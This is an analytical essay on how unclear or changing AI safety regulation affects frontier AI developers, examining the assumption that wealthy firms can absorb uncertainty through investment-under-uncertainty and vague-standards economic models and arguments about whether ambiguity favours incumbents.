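# Regulatory uncertainty and frontier AI developers: what unclear or changing safety rules cost, and who can bear them

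## The assumption that frontier developers can handle uncertainty

Regulatory uncertainty means not knowing what the law requires, whether it will change, or how officials will apply it. Every regulated industry faces some, but companies that build advanced AI face a good deal because governments began writing AI safety law while experts still disagreed about the dangers and about which precautions work. Much of that law concerns frontier developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable available.

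Some scholars think lawmakers should accept the uncertainty, at least for now, by writing broad aims into law and leaving the companies to work out the details. They believe companies of this size can cope without knowing exactly what the law requires. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a chapter for an Oxford University Press handbook, makes this case and lists the assumptions behind its advice, the last of which is that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty.

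### Rules and principles

A government that wants safe motorways can set a speed limit of 70 miles per hour. Drivers then know in advance what the law allows, and speed cameras can do most of the checking. Or the government can require people to "drive at a reasonable speed". Drivers then have to judge what is reasonable on that road in that weather, and an official decides, case by case, whether their judgment was good enough.

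Schuett and colleagues use this example to distinguish rule-based regulation, which prescribes or forbids specific conduct, from principle-based regulation, which states a goal and leaves the method to the firm. A rule might require a developer to evaluate a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it, while a principle might require only that frontier systems be safe and secure. Policymakers decide what a rule requires when they draft it, but the firm must decide what a principle requires when it acts, and the regulator usually has wide discretion to disagree.

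Schuett and colleagues base much of their comparison of rules and principles on Decker's *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation* (2018), a survey for the British government. Rules go out of date, encourage box-ticking and loophole-hunting, and tend to cover some harmless conduct while missing some that is harmful. Principles last longer and cover conduct that nobody foresaw, but they cost more to enforce and leave firms less certain of their duties. Most real regimes mix the two, and Schuett and colleagues consider how specific each requirement should be. They would already make reporting duties quite specific, since it is fairly clear what information governments need. They would also have companies maintain a "responsible capability scaling policy", a company's own plan for which dangerous abilities in a model would trigger which extra safeguards, but would keep that duty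 abstract because experts disagree widely about what safeguards would be adequate.

Overall, they advise starting with principles. Legislators might require developers to reduce the risks from frontier systems to an acceptable level, and regulators and independent third parties would closely monitor how each developer did so. Before deployment, a developer might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Some regulators could even work permanently in developers' offices. Regulators would need considerable flexibility to correct inadequate practices, and governments would urgently need to build up their expertise. As best practices emerge, the approach should probably become more rule-based.

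The authors base this advice on seven assumptions. They assume that nobody yet understands the risks well, that the risks change quickly, and that many safety practices are still new. They assume that developers are best placed to improve those practices, though their incentives diverge from the public interest. They also assume that regulators lack expertise and information, and can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. The seventh assumption is that frontier developers can handle the greater uncertainty that principles would bring, which the authors support in two sentences. They write that only a handful of companies, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, develop frontier systems, and that these companies can handle the uncertainty because they have millions of customers and market capitalisations in the billions.

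If one or more of these assumptions are wrong, the paper says, "a more rules-heavy approach might be preferable". Policymakers might then specify permitted training procedures, list capabilities that models may not have, or cap the computing power used to train a model. The paper sees a better case for such rules where adequate safety measures exist and policymakers can write them down, where people outside the companies can innovate on safety about as well as people inside them, and where legal certainty is a key objective. In 2024, its authors judged that this was not the situation.

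Even if frontier developers handle uncertainty badly, detailed rules are not necessarily the better choice, because the other six assumptions could still hold. If nobody understands a danger, companies would know what a precise rule requires but not whether following it reduces the danger.

### From having money to being unaffected

Laid out in steps, the argument about uncertainty runs like this:

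1. Principles leave developers less certain of their duties than detailed rules would.
2. Only a few companies develop frontier systems, and they are large and valuable.
3. Large and valuable companies can bear this uncertainty without serious harm to themselves or to the purpose of the regulation.
4. The uncertainty is therefore no strong reason to prefer detailed rules.

The conclusion that uncertainty is harmless to wealthy developers depends on an unexplained step. Wealth determines what a company can pay, but unclear law can also affect what it decides to do. Even a rich company has reason to hold back a product that may turn out to be unlawful.

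If the assumption is only that a company like OpenAI can cope with more legal uncertainty than a start-up with ten employees, it is more modest and very likely true. The proposed regime would in any case apply only to frontier developers and spare the vast majority of AI companies. Having so few firms to supervise also helps, regardless of their wealth, because the regulator can discuss with each one what a principle means in its case. But the comparison with small firms doesn't show how much uncertainty changes what the large ones do.

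Market capitalisation is also a poor gauge of spending power. It is the price investors put on all of a company's shares, and bad legal news can lower it. In 2024, two of the three companies named in the paper, OpenAI and Anthropic, were private and had valuations from funding rounds rather than market capitalisations.

Evidence from tax law gives some reason to doubt that having money is enough to handle legal uncertainty. Law professors Scott Baker and Alex Raskolnikov report in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017) that a global accounting firm surveyed 2,580 businesses in 35 jurisdictions, and three quarters said they would pay higher taxes in exchange for greater clarity about acceptable tax planning. Saying yes did not commit them to paying, so the survey is better evidence that firms dislike ambiguity than of how much they would pay to remove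 it.

The professors' theoretical result bears more directly on the assumption because it concerns risk-neutral firms, which care only about the average outcome. A company rich enough to absorb a bad year would probably behave in roughly this way. Even these firms lose from legal uncertainty when regulators are more likely to pursue the worse violations. They are indifferent to some other kinds of uncertainty, such as changes in the likelihood of detection that are unrelated to their own conduct, and they gain from legal uncertainty when they need advance approval from a cautious regulator. So the ability to absorb a loss does not by itself protect a firm from legal uncertainty, and much depends on how officials enforce the law.

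Carbon pricing is a parallel case because its rules may also change. In *The Price of Uncertainty*, Hermwille (2026) argues that politicians who unsettle the carbon dioxide price in the EU's emissions trading system reduce the profits of the companies that moved first to cleaner production. In the Wuppertal Institute's *EU Emissions Trading*, he observes that many industrial companies have the funds to invest, pointing to massive share buybacks by some large corporations. On his account, they hesitate because they lack investments in Europe that look future-proof, and weakening the scheme adds doubt about which rules will apply. Hermwille is arguing for a policy, however, and carbon prices are very different from AI safety duties.

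### Kinds of uncertainty

The phrase "regulatory uncertainty" covers several situations that a developer would deal with in different ways.

*Ambiguity* is uncertainty about what a rule already in force requires. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but a developer may not know how much mitigation is enough.

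*Rule change* is uncertainty about whether and when lawmakers will add, delay, alter or repeal a requirement. A developer planning in the summer of 2024 could not tell whether California would adopt a frontier safety law. The governor vetoed one bill that year and signed a different one in 2025.

*Discretion* is uncertainty about how officials will use powers whose limits nobody has set out in advance. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, a move few developers are likely to have planned for.

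The approach that Schuett and colleagues recommend would produce all of these kinds of uncertainty. Broad principles create ambiguity. Because the plan is to move towards rules later, developers would expect change without knowing when it will come or what the rules will contain. The flexibility that Schuett and colleagues want for regulators is discretion. In defending the seventh assumption, they address only the uncertainty that comes with principles, which is mostly ambiguity, so their defence covers less than the proposal needs.

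Uncertainty about what a law means can also make firms uncertain whether it will last. The law firm Gowling WLG warns that principle-based regulation, if not carefully designed, can create uncertainty that fuels political pressure for deregulation.

The remedies also differ. Official guidance can reduce ambiguity, but it does nothing to stop a legislature from repealing the law next year. Guidance can also fail to reduce ambiguity. *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008) describes how the Financial Services Authority, then the British financial regulator, used a mass of speeches and policy documents to explain its principle of treating customers fairly. Compliance staff and lawyers studied every speech for hints of a change in approach, and worried that they had missed something.

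A clear procedure is the natural remedy for uncertainty about how the government will use its discretion. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, includes a "fair and clearly defined procedure" for prohibiting, restricting or pausing the deployment of a model in the most serious cases. The government would keep this severe power, but developers could better predict when it would be used.

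### Compliance cost and uncertainty cost

A firm's compliance cost is what it spends to meet a requirement it understands, while its uncertainty cost is what it loses because a requirement is unclear or may change. This loss can include legal fees, delays, excessive precautions, more expensive capital and projects the firm gives up.

A hypothetical example shows the difference between compliance cost and uncertainty cost. If a law requires three specific tests before a developer releases a model, and the tests cost $5 million in total, the developer spends $5 million. Under a law that requires only "adequate" testing, the developer cannot know that the regulator would accept the same three tests. It therefore runs five tests for $8 million, pays $1 million for advice, and loses $10 million in sales while it waits to learn what the regulator expects. Of the $19 million total, $5 million is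 compliance cost and $14 million is uncertainty cost.

The split is easy in this example because we know what the regulator would accept. In a real case of ambiguity, nobody knows that, perhaps not even the regulator, and an observer sees only the $19 million. If officials later announce that five tests were the minimum, $3 million of what looked like excess precaution was actually compliance cost. A developer can also guess too low and run only one test, which saves it money but exposes the public to extra risk. Decker reports concerns about both over-compliance and under-compliance by smaller firms in some regimes that rely on broad goals.

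Compliance cost is easier to estimate than the cost of uncertainty, and official methods concentrate on it. The OECD, for example, publishes practical guidance for officials on estimating compliance costs. But these estimates are not evidence about the effects of uncertainty. *Regulatory compliance costs and productivity*, an OECD working paper, associates the increase in US compliance costs since 2012 with 0.5% lower labour productivity and a 0.4 percentage point drop in the share of workers at young firms. Expensive rules could have the same effects even if everyone understood them perfectly.

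### What it means to absorb uncertainty

The authors' word "handle" could mean several things, and so could "absorb". Absorbing uncertainty could mean that a developer can pay for advice, delays and any penalties and still stay in business. It could mean that the developer keeps its investment and release plans unchanged. Or it could mean that its engineers keep doing the safety work that reduces risk most, rather than the work that would look best to an inspector.

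The baseline for judging whether a developer can handle uncertainty is always the same company under a clear rule of similar strictness. A developer that shelves a dangerous model because the law clearly forbids it is complying with the law, so its change of plan doesn't show that it failed to handle uncertainty.

Solvency can be a very weak test of whether a firm can handle uncertainty. Black recounts how five Citigroup traders in London sold €12.9 billion of European government bonds within seconds, then bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. The trades broke no specific rule, but the Financial Services Authority found that the bank had breached two general principles, about due care and about control of the business. It fined the bank £4 million and made it give up £9.96 million in profits. A global bank can pay £14 million with little effect on its finances. But the size of the fine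 does not show whether the case made other banks abandon legitimate trading strategies or improve their risk controls.

An imaginary developer has $20 billion in cash and a new model ready for release in March. The law requires risks to be at an acceptable level, but the regulator has not said what it will accept. The developer delays the release until September and forgoes $600 million in revenue. Meanwhile, its managers learn that the regulator has accepted a rival's safety case. They move fifty engineers from making the model harder to misuse to writing documents that resemble the rival's. The company still has more than $19 billion and is in no danger of failing, but its release is six months late and fewer of its engineers are working to prevent misuse.

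Delay is the less serious of these two failures. Six months of extra caution before releasing a powerful model could hurt customers but benefit everyone else, and some regulators would welcome it. Distorted safety work is harder to excuse because it undercuts a main reason for choosing principles. Schuett and colleagues favour principles partly because developers who can choose their own methods would have an incentive to invent better ones. If ambiguity leads developers to copy whatever the regulator last approved, that benefit shrinks, and the assumption that they are best placed to innovate matters much less in practice.

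Firms regulated by principles face what Black calls interpretive risk, the risk of reading a requirement in a way the regulator rejects. They may respond by acting as conservatively as they would under detailed rules, so a regime meant to give them flexibility leads to cautious and uniform conduct. Black mentions an "arms race" among British financial institutions, each buying the latest and most expensive compliance models from consultants. She says the evidence for this arms race is anecdotal and that no detailed research yet existed on how firms had put the fairness principle into practice. Frontier developers also have less need than retail banks to buy ideas from consultants, because they employ many of the leading safety researchers.

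Each sense of "absorb" calls for different evidence. Solvency can be judged from a company's accounts, which show its cash, borrowing and access to new funding, and from the largest penalty the law allows. Effects on investment and release plans can be judged by comparing spending and launch dates before and after a change in uncertainty, preferably alongside those of similar companies that the change did not affect. Executives' statements about their plans are weaker evidence, since a company that wants lighter regulation has a motive to describe current regulation as paralysing. Studies of other industries can supply some of the missing evidence, to the extent that those industries' investments resemble the training of a large model.

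Evidence on safety work is the hardest to get. Researchers would need to know how safety staff spend their time, whether developers' methods converge on whatever the regulator last accepted, and whether those methods find more of the important faults. Much of this information is proprietary. Decker found little systematic empirical work comparing goals with rules, even for industries that have been regulated for decades. Total spending on safety would not answer these questions, because a company's accounts may not distinguish the cost of copying a rival's paperwork from the cost of finding a dangerous flaw in a model.

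## Economic models of how a firm responds to uncertain rules

There is little direct evidence about safety work, but two sets of economic models can help show whether a company with plenty of money would have any reason to change its behaviour when the law is unclear. Models of investment under uncertainty suit changing rules, because they let a firm spend now or wait until it knows what the law will be. Models of vague standards suit ambiguous rules, because they require a firm to decide how careful to be before anyone tells it how much care is enough.

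### Waiting to learn the rule

Suppose a developer can build a data centre for $1.0 billion. Next year the legislature will choose between a lenient rule, under which the project is worth $1.6 billion, and a strict one, under which it is worth $0.7 billion. The two are equally likely. The developer cannot get its money back once it has built, it cares only about the average outcome, and it discounts next year's money by 10%. In billions of dollars, its choices are worth:

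- Invest now: (0.5 × 1.6) + (0.5 × 0.7) − 1.0 = 0.15
- Wait a year, and invest only if the rule is lenient: 0.5 × (1.6 − 1.0) ÷ 1.1 = 0.27

The developer does better by waiting, even though the project is profitable on average. Waiting costs it about $14 million, because an expected profit of $150 million arrives a year late. But waiting also lets it avoid a 50% chance of losing $300 million under a strict rule, which is worth about $136 million today. Economists call this kind of gain the option value of waiting. If the legislature had already adopted a rule under which the project was worth $1.15 billion, the average of its values under the two possible rules, the developer would build at once.

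*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980 working paper; published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics, 1983) sets out the general principle that an investor should commit to an irreversible project only when the cost of delay exceeds the probability that next period's news will make the investor regret committing, multiplied by the size of the mistake. Good news does not enter this comparison, so improving the best outcomes does not change the decision in Bernanke's model, where delay only raises the construction bill.

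In the data centre example, the value of the lenient outcome matters slightly, because delay also postpones profits. The developer would prefer to build immediately if the lenient outcome were worth more than $4.3 billion, but raising the strict outcome from $0.7 billion to $0.95 billion would have the same effect. A government that wants companies to keep investing while it deliberates can therefore do a lot by limiting how bad the strictest possible rule would be for them, for instance by promising to exempt existing facilities.

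This calculation is the same however much money the developer has. Bernanke points out that his result holds whether investors dislike risk, are indifferent to it, or even enjoy it. A rich company has the same reason as a poor one to avoid the $300 million loss, though it can survive the loss more easily.

High profits don't necessarily remove the incentive to wait either. Bernanke imagines an energy-importing country where foreign exporters have formed a cartel that may or may not last. Investors can build machines that use a lot of energy, which pay very well if the cartel collapses and poorly if it survives. Or they can build energy-saving machines, which pay a middling return in both cases. Either machine is sure to earn more than idle money, which earns nothing, but investors may still build neither until they know more about the cartel, and then build many at once. If the best return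 rose a thousandfold, the middle one a hundredfold and the worst tenfold, investment would probably stop, because choosing the wrong machine would be a much bigger mistake. A developer choosing between two system designs, each suited to a different possible law, has a similar problem.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed this approach into a standard textbook, *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In an earlier paper, *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck suggested that stable and credible policy may do more for investment than tax incentives or interest rates. In the example, a government would have to offer a bonus of about $123 million to make the developer build this year instead of next, or it could get the same result by settling on a middling rule.

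The models mostly concern when firms invest. In Stokey's *Wait-and-see* (2016), a firm unsure about a one-time change in tax policy pauses investment until it knows the outcome, then takes up the projects it had shelved. The long-run effect on how much firms build is less clear. In *The Effects of Irreversibility and Uncertainty on Capital Accumulation* (1999), Abel and Eberly found that greater uncertainty could either raise or lower a firm's expected capital stock compared with what it would be if the firm could reverse its investments. Irreversibility discourages firms from buying equipment, but also leaves them holding equipment they would like to sell.

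Waiting makes sense only if the firm expects to learn something. Bernanke notes that uncertainty that is unlikely to shrink soon does not affect the investment decision. If the legislature were never going to clarify the law, the developer would have no reason to wait and would build now for an expected $150 million. Announcing that detailed rules are coming can therefore cause delay. This complicates the plan by Schuett and colleagues to start with principles and add rules later. Regulators could reduce the problem by saying early which commitments the later rules will not change.

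### When rivals do not wait

At a 10% discount rate, the developer in the example would rather wait seven years for the legislature to decide than build today. No frontier developer would wait that long, because rivals would have taken the market long before then. The example so far assumes that the opportunity will not shrink while the developer waits.

Suppose instead that rivals build in the meantime, so a developer who waits gets only $1.2 billion under the lenient rule. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × (1.2 − 1.0) ÷ 1.1 = $0.09 billion, less than the $0.15 billion from investing now, so the developer builds at once. Investing now is the better choice whenever a developer who waits would get less than $1.33 billion under the lenient rule.

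*Strategic investment under uncertainty*, a review of this literature, describes two simple ways to represent rivals. If the firm expects rivals to arrive, they act as a steady extra cost of waiting. If they may arrive at random, they act as a risk that profits will suddenly drop. Either way, the firm invests earlier. In the example, a developer unsure whether rivals would build during the year would invest now if it thought the chance that they would was above about two in three. The review adds that this method cannot explain why the rivals enter when they do, since they face the same uncertainty and make the same calculation.

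Grenadier (2002), in *Option Exercise Games*, modelled all the firms' decisions together. He found that competition "drastically erodes" the value of waiting, so that firms invest when the expected profit, after all costs, is close to zero. A monopolist would wait for a much higher expected profit.

Only a few companies compete in frontier AI, but in this type of model a handful of rivals is enough to remove most of the extra delay in investment that a monopoly causes. *Preempting Preemptive Investment* (Novy-Marx, 2009) gives formulas for the price at which firms add capacity. If a 1% price cut raises demand by 2%, a monopolist waits until the price is twice the level at which firms in a perfectly competitive market would invest. Two equal firms wait for 1.33 times that level, and extending the formula to five equal firms gives 1.11 times. A monopolist waits longer because new capacity lowers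 the price of everything it already sells, while a firm with a fifth of the market bears only a fifth of that loss.

Even in a competitive market, firms have another reason to delay investing. In the perfectly competitive case, which Novy-Marx takes from work by John Leahy, new investment keeps the price from rising above a certain ceiling. This limits what firms gain from good news but doesn't protect them from bad news, so they require a higher price before investing than they would if demand were certain. These models concern uncertain demand, but an uncertain law also affects all rivals at once.

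The example also assumes that competition costs latecomers more than early movers, since only then does it give a firm a reason to invest sooner. If competition instead cut the lenient outcome to $1.2 billion for all developers, including one that builds today, investing now would lose $50 million on average and waiting would again be better.

Economists disagree about how firms would behave in such a race. Kerry Back and Dirk Paulsen objected that the firms in Grenadier's model commit in advance to an investment plan and keep to it even if a rival departs from its own. Novy-Marx allowed firms to react to each other and found several possible outcomes. They may invest as Grenadier predicted, or as early as perfectly competitive firms. They may also collude by holding back as a monopolist would, provided each can see and punish any departure immediately. Novy-Marx found that a leading firm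 could not permanently shut out rivals just by building early, except in a market where demand is fixed and certain and equipment never wears out. Demand for AI is growing and chips soon become obsolete, so early capacity probably gives a firm a shorter lead than it would in a mature industry. Novy-Marx accepts that early movers can have other advantages, such as products that become more useful as more people adopt them.

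In a competitive race, then, steady investment is weak evidence that legal uncertainty is harmless. In the example, rivalry reduces the developer's expected profit from $270 million to $150 million, and there is a 50% chance that the strict rule will make the data centre it has paid for unprofitable. An observer who looked only at its construction schedule would see no effect. Similarly, a company that would prefer to delay releasing a model until regulators have explained what they consider safe may release it anyway because it expects a rival to release one.

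### Guessing what a vague standard requires

Ambiguity works differently, because the firm has to act before it learns what the rule requires. Suppose a law requires developers to take "reasonable" precautions, and a developer must choose how much to spend on them, *x*, in millions of dollars. A regulator will later decide how much was required. The developer's forecast of that decision is a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on $100 million. If the developer spent less than the required amount, even slightly, it pays a fixed penalty of $200 million.

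The developer wants to minimise its expected total cost:

*C*(*x*) = *x* + 200 × [1 − *F*(*x*)]

Here *F*(*x*) is the probability that the requirement turns out to be *x* or less. Setting the slope of this cost to zero gives the first-order condition:

200 × *f*(*x*) = 1

where *f*(*x*) is the height of the bell curve at *x*. At the best level of precaution, the last dollar spent saves exactly one dollar in expected penalties. For a standard deviation *s*, which measures how vague the standard is, the solution is:

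*x* = 100 + *s* × √(2 ln(200 ÷ (*s*√(2π))))

The developer must also check that this costs less than spending nothing. The results, with money in millions of dollars, are:

| Standard deviation | Spending on precautions | Chance of a penalty | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a clear rule) | 100 | 0% | 100 |
| 5 | 112 | 1% | 114 |
| 40 | 147 | 12% | 171 |
| 60 | 145 | 23% | 190 |
| 80 | 0 | 89% | 179 |

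A little vagueness makes the developer spend extra for a margin of safety, and more vagueness makes it spend more. But as the bell curve flattens, each extra dollar reduces the chance of a penalty by less. At a standard deviation of 80, a dollar saves less than a dollar in expected penalties even at the top of the curve, so the developer spends nothing and expects to be penalized. Spending drops abruptly from about $145 million to zero just above a standard deviation of 60.

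A clear rule would cost the developer $100 million, so uncertainty adds $14 million at a standard deviation of 5 and $71 million at 40. In the second case, the developer would therefore accept a clear rule requiring $170 million of precautions in place of a vague one centred on $100 million.

The example simplifies a model that Calfee and Craswell presented in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission. They discussed its legal applications in *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (1984). One of their illustrations is a railway whose engines throw sparks into nearby fields. The railway can reduce the danger by running fewer trains or fitting spark arresters, but it does not know how much care a court will consider reasonable.

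Calfee and Craswell found that uncertainty about a legal standard gives a firm two opposing incentives. The firm may escape liability even if it is careless, which encourages it to take too little care. But each extra precaution improves its chance of escaping liability, which encourages it to take too much. The second incentive is strongest when a firm that falls just short of the standard must pay for all the harm it causes. If the firm pays only for the harm beyond what the law allowed, falling just short costs it almost nothing, and uncertainty can only lead to too little care.

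These results hold even if the authorities are as likely to demand too much as too little. Calfee and Craswell show that firms will then usually take too much care. The main exception is when the ideal policy would reduce the risk of an accident almost to zero. Expected harm at the ideal level of care is then small, so a firm gains little by making sure it avoids liability. This exception should worry people concerned about AI catastrophes, because the acceptable probability of such accidents is very low.

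In the model, making a vague standard stricter also risks reducing what the developer spends on compliance. With a standard deviation of $40 million, raising the expected requirement from $100 million to $120 million increases the developer's spending from $147 million to $167 million. Raising it to $130 million makes compliance so expensive that the developer gives up and spends nothing, though it would pay the $130 million if the rule were clear. Calfee and Craswell similarly found that tightening the standard can make firms less careful in their version of the model.

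Larger penalties can restore the incentive. If the penalty in the example were $400 million instead of $200 million, the developer facing a standard deviation of 80 would spend $194 million instead of nothing, but that is far more than the regulator is likely to want. The traditional advice is to set the penalty at the harm divided by the probability of punishment, so that an offender with a one-in-four chance of being caught pays four times the harm. Calfee and Craswell show that this penalty can be too high when extra care also lowers the chance of punishment, and that the right multiplier may be below one.

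*Probabilistic Compliance*, an article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, takes a newer approach and makes a less mixed prediction: lower uncertainty tends to lead firms to take more compliant legal positions and make greater private gains. The example also shows greater gains over most of its range, but it suggests that clarifying a moderately vague rule would reduce spending on precautions. If $100 million is the right amount, some of that spending was excessive, but if the regulator has underestimated the danger and the right amount is $150 million, the vague rule happens to produce a better result.

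### When to supply the details

Someone has to work out what safe conduct requires, either before companies act or afterwards. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) defines a rule as a law whose content is decided in advance and a standard as a law whose content is decided when an official applies it to a case. He treats how complicated the law should be as a separate question, since both rules and standards can involve complicated tests.

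Rules usually cost more to write than standards, but standards usually cost more to use, because each firm must predict what officials will decide and the officials must then study each case. Kaplow therefore favours rules where the same question will come up often, and standards where cases are rare or differ widely.

Suppose a detailed rule for testing models costs $30 million to research and write, and saves developers and regulators $3 million in advice and deliberation on each release. It pays for itself after ten releases. Five developers that each release four major models a year would reach that number in six months. If the rule went out of date after three months, however, it would have covered only five releases and saved $15 million, half of what it cost.

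There are few frontier developers and their models change quickly, which are both reasons to leave the details of the rules until later. But developers face many of the same questions with each release, such as which dangerous abilities to test for and how to report a serious incident, so there is also a case for settling some details early. This fits the advice of Schuett and colleagues to make reporting duties specific first. It also suggests that regulators should publish their decisions, so that each company can use the work done on earlier cases instead of repeating it.

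### How well the models fit AI development

It is reasonable to treat much of what developers spend as irreversible. A company that has signed a long contract for computing power generally owes the money whatever the legislature does. But it can often use the same chips to serve existing customers instead of training a new model, so it may lose only part of their value. Reselling the chips would help less than it appears, because a strict law on frontier training would affect every likely buyer of a frontier-scale cluster and, as Bernanke observes, second-hand prices already reflect bad news that affects everyone.

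The models fit less well with the way developers deal with regulators. In the data centre example, the news arrives next year whatever the developer does, but a real developer can often learn sooner by submitting a safety case and seeing how the regulator responds. Bernanke mentions that uncertainty can be a reason to invest when investing itself produces information. Repeated dealings also weaken the incentive to ignore a vague standard. A developer that ignores it this year will meet the same officials next year, when they will know more about the developer and trust it less, so the real penalty is higher than the fine. Officials who talk to a company regularly can also tell it that its precautions are inadequate before punishing it.

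Courts provide such feedback much more slowly. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) examines American tort law, under which injured people can sue for compensation, and finds little if any case law on companies that develop general-purpose frontier models. It is unclear how courts will define such a company's duty of care, or when they will hold it responsible for a criminal's misuse of its model. Most claims settle before judgment, and those that don't can take years or even decades. Developers therefore have little reason to delay a project until courts settle these questions, but they must guess at the standard in the meantime.

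Penalties in AI law need not match harm, so neither of Calfee and Craswell's damage rules fits exactly. A regulator may fine a company before its model has hurt anyone. But compensation for a catastrophe could exceed everything the company owns, and van der Merwe and colleagues point out that tort law then cannot give it enough financial incentive to be careful. The fixed penalty in the example is also cruder than most real ones. A developer would have less reason to adopt a large margin of safety under a scheme that punishes small shortfalls lightly.

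The most serious mismatch is that the vague-standards model treats precaution as a single quantity, which the firm chooses and the authorities can measure. Safety work consists of many activities, some much more visible to officials than others. The model predicts how much a developer spends to satisfy the law, but not how much that spending improves safety. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that liability for negligence may lead companies to reduce their legal exposure instead of the danger itself. For example, a company might avoid investigating what its AI model can do because a written record of the risk could later help someone sue it.

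Wealth changes some of the results. A company that could not pay the $200 million would have less to fear from it. Calfee and Craswell show that dislike of risk strengthens the incentive to overcomply, so a company rich enough to be indifferent to risk has one less reason to take excessive care. Where fines rise with turnover, as they can under the EU's AI Act, a larger company faces a larger penalty and has more reason to be cautious. But a company that can pay every penalty in full still gains from waiting for news and has to guess what a vague standard means. If the standard is only moderately vague for the size of the penalty, the company spends more on precautions than a clear rule would require, but if the standard is vague enough, it spends less, however much money it has.

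## Economic arguments on whether uncertainty favours established firms

A vague law can cost a large company a lot of money and still leave it better off if it costs the company's competitors more. Critics of AI regulation often say that unclear safety rules help incumbents, the firms already established in a market, in this way. Economists have found reasons to expect both this effect and its opposite, and the answer depends in large part on which competitor is being considered.

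### How unclear law could protect large firms

Working out what a law means costs roughly the same however much a firm sells. If legal advice costs $500,000, that is 10% of revenue for a firm with $5 million in sales and 0.001% for a firm with $50 billion.

This gives the large firm an advantage only if both firms need the same advice and the small one can't get it more cheaply. A small developer can sometimes spend less by copying a larger rival's published safety policy, or by waiting to see how the regulator responds to it. A large company with many products in many countries also has more legal questions to answer.

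A clear rule requiring a $500,000 test would burden the small firm just as heavily, so the argument applies to compliance costs as much as to uncertainty. Vague rules add to the burden because each firm must pay for its own interpretation, as Kaplow's comparison of rules and standards implies.

Legal advice may also be a small part of the cost of uncertainty. Suppose a new model would add 12% to each firm's annual revenue. A one-month delay would then cost each firm 1% of its annual revenue, which is $50,000 for the small firm and $500 million for the large one. Including legal advice, the small firm loses 11% of its revenue and the large firm 1%. Free guidance from the regulator would help the small firm most, because nearly all its loss is legal fees, while quick decisions would help the large firm most, because nearly all its loss comes from delay.

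Large firms may also find it easier to fund themselves through a long period of uncertainty. Google can fund AI development from advertising, so a bad ruling on one model does not threaten the whole company. Lenders charge young firms more because they fear bankruptcy and find it hard to judge these firms' legal position. Without these problems, the large firms' advantage should in theory be small, because investors can spread their own risks by holding shares in many companies.

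Insurance can narrow this gap. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites scholars who argue that insurance encourages innovation and competition because smaller companies struggle to spread risk themselves. A large company can also be vulnerable if it isn't diversified. If it mainly sells access to AI models, one adverse change in AI law could hurt it badly, even if investors value it at hundreds of billions of dollars.

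Incumbents can influence what a vague law comes to mean. They answer consultations, send experts to the committees that write technical standards, and bring test cases. In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), the legal scholar Marc Galanter observed that parties who go to court often can settle the cases they expect to lose and fight the ones likely to set a helpful precedent. A frontier developer could similarly set a precedent with the first safety case it submits. If the regulator approves a testing programme that needs 200 specialists, and that programme becomes the normal standard, a rival with 30 employees may have trouble meeting it. This argument depends on the law being vague, since a detailed law leaves officials less to decide, though large firms can also lobby the legislators who write the details.

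An incumbent might even want regulation because of what it costs rivals. Lobbying for regulations that disadvantage them is one form of a strategy that the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman analysed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A firm that raises its competitors' costs can profit straight away, even if they all stay in business, because they have to charge more and so it can too. If it cut prices to drive them out instead, it would have to lose money first and hope to recover it later.

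Suppose a market leader has 100 million subscribers, and a new law raises its monthly cost per subscriber by $1 and its smaller rivals' by $3. If the market price then rises by $2, the leader earns an extra $1 per subscriber, or $100 million a month, less whatever it loses from people who cancel. If the price rises by only 50 cents, the leader earns 50 cents less per subscriber. The leader gains from the law if the price it can charge rises by more than its own average cost.

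This condition is hard for AI safety law to meet. A one-off legal bill does not make it more expensive to serve the next customer, so it raises prices only if it drives some rivals out or keeps new ones from entering. The law must also reach the rivals whose costs determine the market price, and those may be the suppliers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The industry analyst Nick Patience (2026) argues in *Edition 15* that such models limit what the leading laboratories can charge, even if they don't win market share. If the law doesn't reach the developers of these models, it raises the leader's costs but leaves the market price unchanged.

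An incumbent that wanted to burden its rivals could do so with a clear but expensive requirement. It would not need a vague law, which would also subject the incumbent to an official's judgment.

### How unclear law could favour small firms

Regulators with few staff are likely to start with the companies whose products reach the most people, and plaintiffs prefer defendants who can pay, so large firms tend to become the test cases. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, to withdraw models.

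Other developers then learn from the test case without paying for it. If a leading developer spends $20 million on a dispute that settles what "adequate testing" means, ten smaller rivals can read the decision and follow it. The leader gets some influence over the answer, so going first is an opportunity as well as a burden.

Many duties in frontier safety law also exempt smaller developers, through thresholds of computing power, spending or revenue. The argument that legal bills take a larger share of a small firm's revenue has little force for exempt firms. They have to establish that the law does not apply to them, and perhaps watch for amendments, but they do not have to work out what level of risk is acceptable.

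Other small firms are subject to the law but have little to lose by breaking it. Economists call a firm judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay what it might owe. As Trout explains, this caps the firm's possible losses and so weakens its incentive to be careful.

In the earlier example of a vague standard, with a standard deviation of $40 million, a large company spends $147 million on precautions, although a clear rule would require only $100 million. Suppose a small firm faces the same vague standard but has only $60 million that the regulator could take. Each extra dollar it spends on precautions saves it at most about 60 cents in expected penalties, so it spends nothing.

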